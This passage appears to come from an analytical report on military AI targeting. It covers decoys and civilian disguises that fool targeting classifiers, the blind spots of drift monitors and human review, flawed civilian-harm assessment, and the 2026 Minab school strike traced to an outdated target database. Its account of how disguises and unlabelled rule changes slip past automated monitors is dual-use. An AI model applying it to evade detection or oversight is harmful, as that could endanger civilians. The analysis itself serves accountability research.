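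Ordinary camouflage may matter more. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because "they are all still camouflaged". Matviyuk, whose company deploys such drones at the front, should know roughly how well they work and has no obvious reason to understate it. But this is an estimate, not a test result, and it does not show how much camouflage contributes to the misses without a figure for uncamouflaged targets or for human observers looking at the same camouflaged ones. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. A human operator at Aero Center always orders the final strike, to protect civilians.

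Decoys work the other way round, by producing false detections. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites media reports that unarmed decoys made up half of the drone swarms Russia launched at Ukraine. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500. Its defence ministry says its mid-range strike drones can tell decoys from real Russian equipment (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, 2026). That claim is hard to assess without an error rate for decoys newer than the training data. Maurin expects that a new decoy may succeed until the other side has confirmed examples to train on. Maurin founded a company that makes decoys, but describes the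 effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result.

Disguising military vehicles as civilian ones is the most dangerous adaptation for civilians. Militarnyi's *Russians Use Civilian Cars to Deliver Fuel to Frontline Troops* (2026) describes a convoy of private cars from Dagestan carrying a ton of petrol for Russian units, and an army truck in northern Crimea that was freshly painted blue and had a civilian dump truck's body but still had military plates. It also cites a monitoring group's report that a Russian command had ordered the large-scale use of civilian-looking vehicles to carry fuel towards Crimea. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russians are increasing ammunition transfers through Mariupol* (2026), Petro Andriushchenko, who heads the Center for the Study of Occupation, said that up to 20 fuel tankers and blue-painted trucks a day were carrying ammunition through the area.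 Viktoria Veselova's *Удари по Криму*, a Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda, says some fuel for Crimea travels in vehicles marked as an emergency service. Soldiers have also advanced in civilian clothes to avoid detection from the air, according to a Ukrainian military intelligence report relayed in UNITED24 Media's *Russian Troops Employ New Tactics Involving Civilian Disguises on Orikhiv Front* (2026).

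These reports come from Ukrainian officials, Ukrainian media and groups that monitor the occupation, all of whom have an interest in showing that Russia hides among civilians. The reports are fairly consistent, though, and some include photographs or video. They are weaker evidence of adaptation to AI in particular, because drones that people fly and aim would give Russia the same reason to disguise its trucks.

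Retraining can overcome stripes much more easily than civilian disguises. Stripes are covariate shift, since a striped truck is still a military truck. With enough examples, striped trucks might even become easier for a model to detect than plain ones, because civilians do not paint their trucks that way. But a blue tanker full of ammunition can look exactly like one taking petrol to a filling station. If 20 of the 200 blue trucks on a road carry ammunition and nothing visible distinguishes them, the best possible model gives each truck a 10 percent chance of being hostile. More pictures won't improve that estimate. The army would need other information, such as where each truck was loaded.

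### Civilians who start to match the old pattern

A cue can lose its meaning because fighters abandon it, because civilians adopt it, or both. Take driving at night without headlights, again with 100 hostile vehicles and 900 civilian ones:

| Stage | Hostile vehicles without lights | Civilian vehicles without lights | Share that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was trained | 40 | 9 | 82% |
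| After most fighters stop | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| After frightened civilians start | 5 | 90 | 5% |

A model that learned this cue at the first stage would still assign each of these vehicles about an 82 percent chance of being hostile at the last stage. By then, 90 of the 95 belong to civilians, most of whom turned off their lights because they feared being attacked.

United Nations in Ukraine (2026) reported that many civilians from front-line communities describe feeling hunted by short-range drones while shopping, cycling or walking their dogs. They probably change when and how they travel, but nobody has measured whether this makes them look more like fighters to a model. Casualty figures also don't show that the disguised trucks have raised the civilian toll. In their half-year figures, UN monitors verified fewer civilian casualties in occupied territory, where those trucks drive, than in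 2025. But most reports of disguised trucks date from June or later, so these figures would show little of any effect.

The law of war allows camouflage and decoys, but it forbids fighters to kill or wound by pretending to be civilians. When they break this rule, the other side still owes civilians the same protection. An army may reply that this rewards the disguise, and that the ammunition disguised vehicles carry through will kill people too. That harm is real and justifies some response. If 60 of the 100 hostile vehicles now look civilian, then about 6 percent of all civilian-looking vehicles are hostile, up from perhaps 1 percent. That increase could justify a checkpoint or an extra hour of watching, but it falls far short of justifying an attack on a driver about whom nothing else is known, however much the disguised fighters are to blame for the suspicion.

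### Are human analysts any better?

Disguises deceive people too. A truck that looks civilian in every visible way will deceive an analyst as well as a model. Navies painted ships in dazzle patterns in the First World War, long before classifiers existed. In January 2025, Maurin, then in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a trench that Russian troops might already have taken. Two minutes later, two soldiers came out of a bunker there to check, apparently with a prisoner, and a drone overhead saw them.

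People have an advantage over models when a disguise is merely unfamiliar, because they can learn it from a one-sentence description. An officer can tell every analyst by radio that Russian trucks now have stripes. To teach a model the same thing, developers have to collect and label thousands of images, then retrain, test and install the model. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, counted this among the largest obstacles to using machine learning in combat, since the best models then took days to train. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes software that runs on compact chips, which fit many kinds of drone. Training time is probably a smaller problem for that software, but developers still need time to collect the images and find out which vehicles in them were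 hostile. A large model that accepts written instructions might be told about the stripes as easily as an analyst, but it would not fit on such a chip.

If developers need r weeks to update a model and the enemy changes its appearance every T weeks, the model is out of date about r/T of the time, as long as r is smaller than T. The analyst Michael Kofman told Michigan Public (2025) that drone warfare in Ukraine typically evolves every three to four months. If the enemy's appearance changed every 15 weeks and an update took 3, the model would be out of date 20 percent of the time. But Kofman was describing drone warfare in general, and repainting a truck takes far less than three months. If the enemy repaints its trucks every two weeks, a model that takes three weeks to update is always out of date.

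Once an update is ready, every drone can receive it, whereas new analysts have to learn what the old ones knew. But drones running the same model also make the same mistakes, so a disguise that works on one will probably work on all of them. Feldman and colleagues warn that relying on one best model creates a single point of failure. Analysts differ more from one another, and one who becomes suspicious can warn the rest.

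Quick adjustment can harm civilians, though. Soldiers who hear in the morning that the enemy is using blue trucks may suspect every blue truck by the afternoon, without anyone deciding how much suspicion the news justifies. With a model, somebody at least has to choose a new threshold, and other people can ask how many civilian vehicles it will flag.

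## Who would notice that a model's judgment was out of date?

Someone has to suspect that a model's judgment has gone wrong before anyone asks how many civilian vehicles it will flag. Monitoring software, operators, commanders, lawyers, post-strike assessors, outside investigators and the people attacked could each detect part of the problem, but none of them can see all of it. Commanders know that a rule has changed but seldom see the model's individual outputs. The people attacked know whether they were fighters, but they usually don't know that a model was involved. Outdated judgment is hardest to notice when a rule has changed, because the incoming cases may look the same as before.

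### What monitoring software can detect

A drift detector is a program that compares recent cases with older ones and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Some detectors examine only the model's inputs and outputs. A common measure for this is the population stability index. The software sorts cases into bands and compares each band's share of the old cases, q, with its share of the new ones, p:

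PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q).

The index is 0 if the shares are identical, and by a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.2 counts as drift. In the earlier invented example, 40 percent of proposed strikes had 0 or 1 expected civilian deaths, 35 percent had between 2 and 10, and 25 percent had more. If the fighting moves into a city and the shares become 20, 30 and 50 percent, the index is about 0.32, which is high enough to trigger the alarm. If headquarters instead lowers the limit from 10 deaths to 1 and the mix of proposals stays the same, the index is 0, although 35 of every 100 answers are now wrong.

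If officers obey the new order and withhold 30 of the 35 newly forbidden proposals, the index rises to about 0.54, which triggers the alarm. The alarm therefore goes off when officers are already preventing most of the breaches, but not when software generates the proposals and nobody filters them.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four such monitors on 1.37 million loans from 11 years of Lending Club data. They tracked the inputs, the model's scores, its confidence and the uncertainty of its predictions. The monitors responded when Solozobov altered the inputs, but all four readings stayed exactly the same in every period when Solozobov changed only the right answers (the labels). This was inevitable because none of the monitors receives the labels, and Solozobov presents it as a check on a known blind spot. *Flexible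 and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states the general rule that, without labels, a detector can find a change only if it also shows in the inputs.

These detectors also raise false alarms because, as *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) notes, they have trouble telling noise from real change. In Solozobov's loan data, ordinary change over the years pushed the combined warning score to its maximum in the later periods. A war changes faster than a loan market, so an army using such a monitor might see a warning most of the time and learn to ignore it.

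Most detectors instead track the model's error rate and raise an alarm when it worsens, according to *STUDD* (2021). Suppose a model has been wrong in 10 percent of cases. In a new batch of n reviewed cases, chance alone makes the observed rate vary, with a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / n).

Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the observed error rate is more than three standard errors above the old rate of 10 percent. With 100 reviewed cases, the alarm threshold is 19 percent, so a true error rate of 35 percent would almost certainly trigger it. With only 10 reviewed cases, the threshold rises to 38 percent, and the detector would miss the same increase about half the time.

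This method can detect a changed rule only after somebody has judged enough new cases under it. Solozobov writes that banks wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. An army may never learn whether the man it killed was a fighter. If it instead treats its officers' recorded decisions to accept or reject outputs as the right answers, and the officers accept nearly everything, the measured error rate will be close to zero whether or not the model is correct.

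### What operators can see

An operator sees the model's output next to the image or file it came from, and can tell when a yellow box surrounds a rock. Noticing a vehicle the model missed is harder, because the operator would have to search the whole image again. A score based on phone records gives the operator even less to check. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that an Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names felt he had "zero added-value as a human".

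If the screen shows eight expected deaths and today's limit is one, an operator who knows the limit will see the conflict. An outdated definition is much harder to spot, because the word "fighter" looks the same on the screen whether or not the people who labelled the training data counted money changers as fighters.

Operators may also defer to the model when they could have caught its mistake. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and until recently there was little evidence of how strongly it affects soldiers.

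*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each. In most rounds they gave a first answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as extensively tested or as still in testing, and was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education, who did the same task in 2022.

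The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages are shares of all trials, including those where the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and members of the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences. This is good news for armies, because it suggests future officers do not simply defer to a machine.

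The bottom row of the table probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and about 44 percent of rounds had AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials. That is almost exactly the number in the table, so the count appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Because only switching answers counted as following advice, a cadet who was right at first and had the AI agree would be counted as not following correct advice.

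The lower rate of wrong switches is better supported, but it comes from a situation unlike using an outdated model. The cadets could see the correct answer in the picture, but a picture would not show that headquarters had changed a rule. They also saw only ten cases, with advice that was wrong about half the time. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A model that was right for months before a rule changed would count as consistently accurate. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

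The cadets' attention to testing, though usually wise, could work against them when a model is outdated. They switched answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. An outdated model may truthfully be described as extensively tested even if all the testing took place before the rule changed.

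### What commanders and lawyers can see

Commanders and their lawyers are the first to know that a rule has changed, because they write or receive the order. A lawyer who reads that money changers no longer count as targets could ask at once which models rely on the old definition. To answer, the developers would need a record of what each label meant when people assigned it.

Without such a record, commanders have to infer that a model is out of date from the proposals that reach them, and they are more likely to notice when rules have loosened than when they have tightened. After rules loosen, a model that still applies the old limit proposes fewer targets than the new orders allow, and commanders who want more will ask why. If the rules tighten instead, the list of targets stays as long as it was, so commanders have no shortage to ask about, and an officer with too many targets can start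 at the top of the list.

Commanders may not even be able to find out which strikes involved a model. On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command, said soon afterwards that computer vision had helped identify the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

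The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither shows that a model caused al-Rawi's death. But if the second is accurate, Central Command could not, even internally, compare the error rates of strikes that did and did not use Maven, or tell whether Maven's share of the errors had risen.

### What post-strike assessors can see

After a strike, assessors try to establish whether it harmed civilians. Their findings could supply the labels that an error-rate detector needs, but only for a small and unrepresentative share of strikes.

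Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, and 200 of them are wrong, meaning that they hit someone or something that current orders protect. People report 60 of the 200, and the army accepts 15 of those reports. Then

recorded error rate = true error rate × share reported × share accepted = 20% × 30% × 25% = 1.5%.

This is the problem of selective labels again. The 1.5 percent would mislead less if it at least rose and fell with the true rate. But suppose the reviewers have time to complete only 15 cases, however many reports arrive:

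| | Before | After errors double |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong strikes | 200 | 400 |
| Reported | 60 | 120 |
| Accepted | 15 | 15 |
| Recorded error rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A detector that used only the accepted cases would find no change. The number of reports has doubled, which is a reason to count reports as well. But the number of reports also depends on whether journalists can reach the area and whether the phones work. If the share of wrong strikes that people report falls from 30 to 15 percent, 400 wrong strikes produce the same 60 reports that 200 did before.

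The accepted cases also differ from the others because a strike that kills 80 people attracts more attention than one that kills a man alone in his car. If 20 of the 200 wrong strikes were large, and people reported 18 of those but only 42 of the 180 small ones, large strikes would make up 10 percent of the errors but 30 percent of the reports. Developers who retrained a model on those reports would learn most about the errors that were easiest to see.

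Real casualty counts show a similar gap. In the war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the US-led coalition acknowledged killing 1,417 civilians, while Airwars estimated at least 8,300. For the 2025 campaign in Yemen, the Department of War acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in three incidents in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. Airwars counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The official count therefore includes about two-thirds of Airwars' minimum for deaths but only a tenth of its minimum for incidents, and a detector that counts wrong strikes would need a record of the incidents.

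Airwars' figures are not definitive either, since they rely largely on local reports. But they are close to the US military's where both exist. The US accepted five deaths from a strike on Sanaa, where Airwars had initially found three or four, and 80 from the attack on the port of Ras Isa, where Airwars found at least 84. Most of the gap in Yemen therefore comes from incidents that the military has not accepted, 15 of which it was still assessing in February 2026.

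The official procedure explains some of the delay. Assessors first try to match a report to a known US operation, and if they find none, they may recommend stopping there. If they continue, they ask whether it is "more likely than not" that the operation harmed civilians. In all three Yemen cases, the area was contested, so they interviewed no witnesses, visited no sites, and relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources. The report also gives inconsistent casualty figures for a strike near Saada. Its table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, but the text reverses these numbers.

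Corrections can take years. On April 1, 2018, a US airstrike near El Burr in Somalia killed a woman and a child. In 2025, after civil society groups sent new information, Africa Command concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. By then, any model in use in 2018 would probably have been replaced several times.

Even when the military accepts a report of civilian harm, its assessment rarely mentions a model. Airwars has reviewed US assessments, including more than 1,000 that the military released to The New York Times in 2022, and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. The Pentagon's instruction lists finding the causes of harm as one purpose of an assessment. An assessor who followed it fully would have to ask whether a model proposed the target and, if so, which rule the model was applying.

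A further problem arises if the assessor and the model use the same definition of a fighter. The US count of civilian casualties leaves out people who lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. If a loose definition classes a man as a fighter before the strike, an assessor who relies on the same file afterwards won't count his death as a civilian casualty. The Intercept (2020) reported experts' view that relaxed targeting standards in Somalia may have led the US to count more dead civilians as combatants. The official report for 2025 also records no civilian deaths from the US strikes on boats that the government says carried "narco-terrorists". Officials quoted in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) called this result "sickening" and a "joke". Whoever is right about the people on the boats, the figure of zero depends on their legal status as much as on the number killed.

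The military's capacity to assess civilian harm has also shrunk. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Officials said the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. According to the Department of War Inspector General, the Army stopped funding a shared database of civilian harm that was due to start operating in October 2025, and the programme's steering committee had not met since December 2024. On the day the inspector general's findings appeared, the top US commander in the Iran war said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools (The Intercept, 2026).

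The centre is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. If the assistant sorts incoming reports quickly, nine people could get through more of them, and the recorded error rate might start to follow the true one. But if its developers train it on past assessments, it could learn to dismiss the kinds of reports that assessors dismissed before. Turse does not describe the assistant's training data.

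In Gaza, the Israeli military may often have made no assessment after a strike. The New York Times investigation of Israel's rules reported that the military routinely failed to review strikes for civilian harm. Sources told +972 Magazine that, to save time, the army skipped its usual damage assessment for strikes on men whom Lavender had marked as low-ranking militants. If so, the army often did not learn whether the intended man had died, let alone whether he was a militant, and the model's classification would have stayed in his file uncorrected.

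### What outside investigators can see

Outside investigators can count strikes and deaths without the military's permission, so their figures do not depend on how many cases official reviewers can process. What they usually cannot see is which strikes involved a model. The most ambitious attempt to work around this is Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars study of Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its figures:

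| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The increase in strikes does not rule out a role for Maven, because one of its aims was to find more targets faster.

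The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this is weak evidence that the risk per strike increased. If the risk had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large roughly one time in four.

The rules in Somalia had also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country an area of active hostilities, which removed the Obama administration's near-certainty rule there. Commanders at lower levels gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without Maven. The new rules also applied during the last nine months of the "before" period, so the study compares a mixture of strict and loose rules with loose rules alone. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived would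 reduce this problem but leave few strikes to count.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and writes that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used it. The study shows that civilian deaths rose after Maven's introduction, and it found no evidence for the claim that the software made targeting safer. It cannot show that Maven caused the rise. It also cannot show whether the models were out of date, since an up-to-date model might also have contributed to more strikes under looser rules. To test that, investigators would need the model's output for each strike and the rule in force that day, both of which are secret.

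The choice of Somalia may have made errors harder to notice. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. An army that tests a new model where mistakes do little political damage is also testing it where fewer outsiders are watching.

### What the people attacked can see

Survivors and relatives often know who the dead were, which is the fact that matters most. The survivor of the 2019 strike at Barisha knew what he and his friends had been doing that evening, but he could not have known that Maven had played a part. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

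The military knew how it had found the vehicle but rejected the survivor's account of who was inside. To tell whether a model's standard was out of date, somebody would have to combine the survivor's evidence with the model's output and the orders in force. Nobody is known to have done this for any strike.

Reporting a death is also difficult. US assessors need the date, time and exact location of an incident, and some indication that a US operation caused it. A family under bombardment may not know whose aircraft dropped the bomb. If a strike kills everyone in a house, a neighbour or a distant relative has to make the report. In 2025, Africa Command acted on six reports of civilian harm, only two of which came through its public reporting portal. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence from the US military, but it did not explain how the strike came about.

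### People who still judge cases without the model

Before a strike, someone could discover that a model's standard was outdated by judging the case without the model and comparing the answers. This requires people who can still make the judgment themselves. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people develop moral skills, like practical ones, through repeated practice, and may lose them if machines take over the decisions that would have provided it. Vallor calls this moral deskilling and compares it to the way factory automation devalued the skills of machinists and artisans. Vallor's examples include military decisions. Vallor also allows that technology could help people develop new moral skills.

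In targeting, the worry is that officers who have spent years approving a model's proposals may no longer have their own view of how much harm is excessive, and so would have nothing to compare with the model's answer. This argument is plausible, especially for officers who start their careers with such a system and never learn to work without it.

There is no direct evidence that this happens to officers, because no army has published a study that tested their unaided judgment before and after months of working with a model. The West Point experiment took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not measure a gradual loss of skill. Its results are mixed on whether being good at a task helps people resist bad advice. The cadets were right 77 percent of the time in the practice rounds, against 52 percent for the public, and they followed wrong advice less often. But once Kahn and colleagues controlled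 for whether people were cadets or members of the public, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. The task, recognising aircraft, also calls for little moral judgment.

People who judge without a model make terrible mistakes too. In 2015, two years before Maven began, the US military bombed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and killed 42 staff and patients. General John F. Campbell told senators that the hospital was "mistakenly struck" (Hathaway and Khan, *“Mistakes” in War*, 2024). People who judge without the model are useful for detecting drift even if they are no more accurate than it is, because they are less likely to make the same errors. When they disagree with the model, there is reason to review the case.

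That use depends on when the analysts see the model's answer. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases because a rule has changed. Analysts who judge the cases first, as the cadets did, might disagree with it in 16 of the 20. If they see the model's answer first, they might overrule only 6. New analysts who learned the job from files the model had labelled might overrule none. If we ignore the analysts' own mistakes, agreement between people and the model would rise from 84 to 94 to 100 percent, while the model stayed wrong in the same 20 cases. An army that kept a standing panel of analysts who never saw the model's outputs could still measure the 84 percent. An army that measured only how often operators accepted the model's proposals would see agreement reach 100 percent and might take it as a sign that the model was improving.

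## What does the Minab school strike show about outdated judgments?

Even when someone notices that a judgment is out of date, the correction may never reach the people who rely on it. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The official US target database still listed the building as a naval facility, although an American analyst had flagged changes there in 2019. The strike shows that a stored judgment can stay in use after the facts behind it have changed, which matters for models because they learn from stored judgments. It is not evidence of a trained model drifting, since public reporting describes an old human classification that nobody corrected.

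### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* adds that the watchtowers were gone, and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school had also had an online presence for years.

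The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. US Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

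Repeated review makes an entry look well checked but adds little protection if every reviewer starts from the same label. A lawyer who reads "naval facility" and asks whether the law permits an attack on a naval facility will correctly answer yes. Just Security argues that the military's own legal review would not have exposed the error if it relied on the old classification.

Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, roughly three years after the fence went up. If both dates are right, the image probably already showed a school, and the label was older than the image.

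Officials had another chance to correct their data just before the war. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. If the sources are right, officials knew that some of their data were old but not which entries were wrong.

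Officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data, according to a report, cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), on the military's preliminary inquiry. Three missiles hit the compound during morning lessons, when between 170 and 264 pupils were there. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. It is not publicly known whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles.

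However, a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). If so, the strike combined a new report about a person with an old label for a building. A target file can look current because one part of it is new, even if nobody has checked the rest for a decade.

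### How many people died

The published death tolls range from 156 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) contains the two lowest.

| Who gave the figure | Total killed | Children | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 schoolchildren | Shalev |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Legal analysis of the strike | At least 165 | Not given separately | Just Security |
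| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | At least 175 | Not given separately | Human Rights Watch |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | The New Arab |

The lower figures are probably closer to the truth. The prosecutor broke the total down into schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, although these add up to 155, one short of the total. The UN mission's separate count came within one of the prosecutor's total. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, but did not produce its own total.

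### The database and the optional check

The entry for the building was in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the DIA oversees and the US military treats as the authoritative record of targets. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

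Even slow change makes such a database unreliable. If a share c of listed buildings changes use each year and nobody updates the entries, the share that is wrong after n years is

1 − (1 − c)^n.

Suppose one building in 200 changes use each year, so c = 0.005. After ten years, about 49 of every 1,000 entries are wrong. Nobody has published the real rate for Iran, but the example shows why an error like the one at Minab need not be unusual. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

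Target vetting is meant to check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but US doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. The civilian-harm teams that Hegseth had cut also help confirm that targets are military, according to Michigan Public.

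Vetting would have caught the error only if the vetters had checked sources outside the database. That would have been easy, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

### What is official

The Pentagon had still not published the findings of its investigation by October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was unsure, then promised to accept the investigation's results, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to acknowledging American responsibility when he said on May 19 that the strike "correlated" with an American missile. Central Command had received the findings in April, according to Egypt Independent, which cited an official who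 attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

Almost everything known about the database, the analyst's note and the ignored warnings comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists. Their accounts agree that the data were outdated but give less information about who should have updated the entry.

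The UN mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, US forces' failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target was reckless, not just negligent, because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The United States did not reply to the mission's requests for information. The mission's members are independent experts who do not speak for the UN, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) notes, and no court has tested their conclusion.

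Lawyers disagree about whether relying on old data can be a war crime. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning about the school, although its author has no doubt that US forces committed war crimes elsewhere in the conflict. Just Security describes the strike as a breach of the duty to verify targets, but argues that stale database entries fall well short of the intent that a war crime requires. It suggests dereliction of duty under US military law as a more realistic charge. It also argues that commanders would probably not be liable without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The warnings CNN described come close to that, but they were about the age of the data in general, not this building.

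### What kind of error this was

The building changed between 2013 and 2026, but the database still held the old classification, without the evidence that had once justified it. This was not concept drift, because the rule on schools had stayed the same. An analyst shown a current image of the playground would have identified the building as a school under the rules of either year.

A trained model might have done better or worse than the database, depending on its inputs. A model that classified the building from a recent image could have detected the sports field, but one that received the database's label as an input would probably have repeated the label.

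Training on the database could spread the error. Suppose the database contains 80 former military buildings that are now fenced off and have playgrounds, and 50 of them are still labeled "military". A model trained on recent images with these labels would learn that such a building has about a 63 percent chance (50/80) of being military. It would then apply that figure to similar schools that no analyst had misclassified. Correcting the 50 entries afterwards would not correct the model until developers retrained it.

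### Did AI contribute?

Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor that humans were to blame for choosing the school, not AI, as was first speculated (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They said the site would have come from a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake, since a closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

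The first part of this account fits what other reporters later learned about the database. The claim that AI would have caught the error is less certain, because nobody has reported a test in which a model tried to pick out Minab from hundreds of real naval sites. The military already had computer-vision software for comparing satellite images, but reviewers normally used it only on targets they had already flagged as odd, not to look for changes that nobody suspected.

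Bloomberg has since reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. If so, AI software played some part in the strike. But this would not show that a learned model judged the building to be military, because Maven may only have read the label in the database and ranked the site by its supposed importance. Just Security describes this possibility as software passing on an old error with a "false aura of analytical confidence". Officials have said that an error by an AI targeting system is unlikely, though investigators were examining the question.

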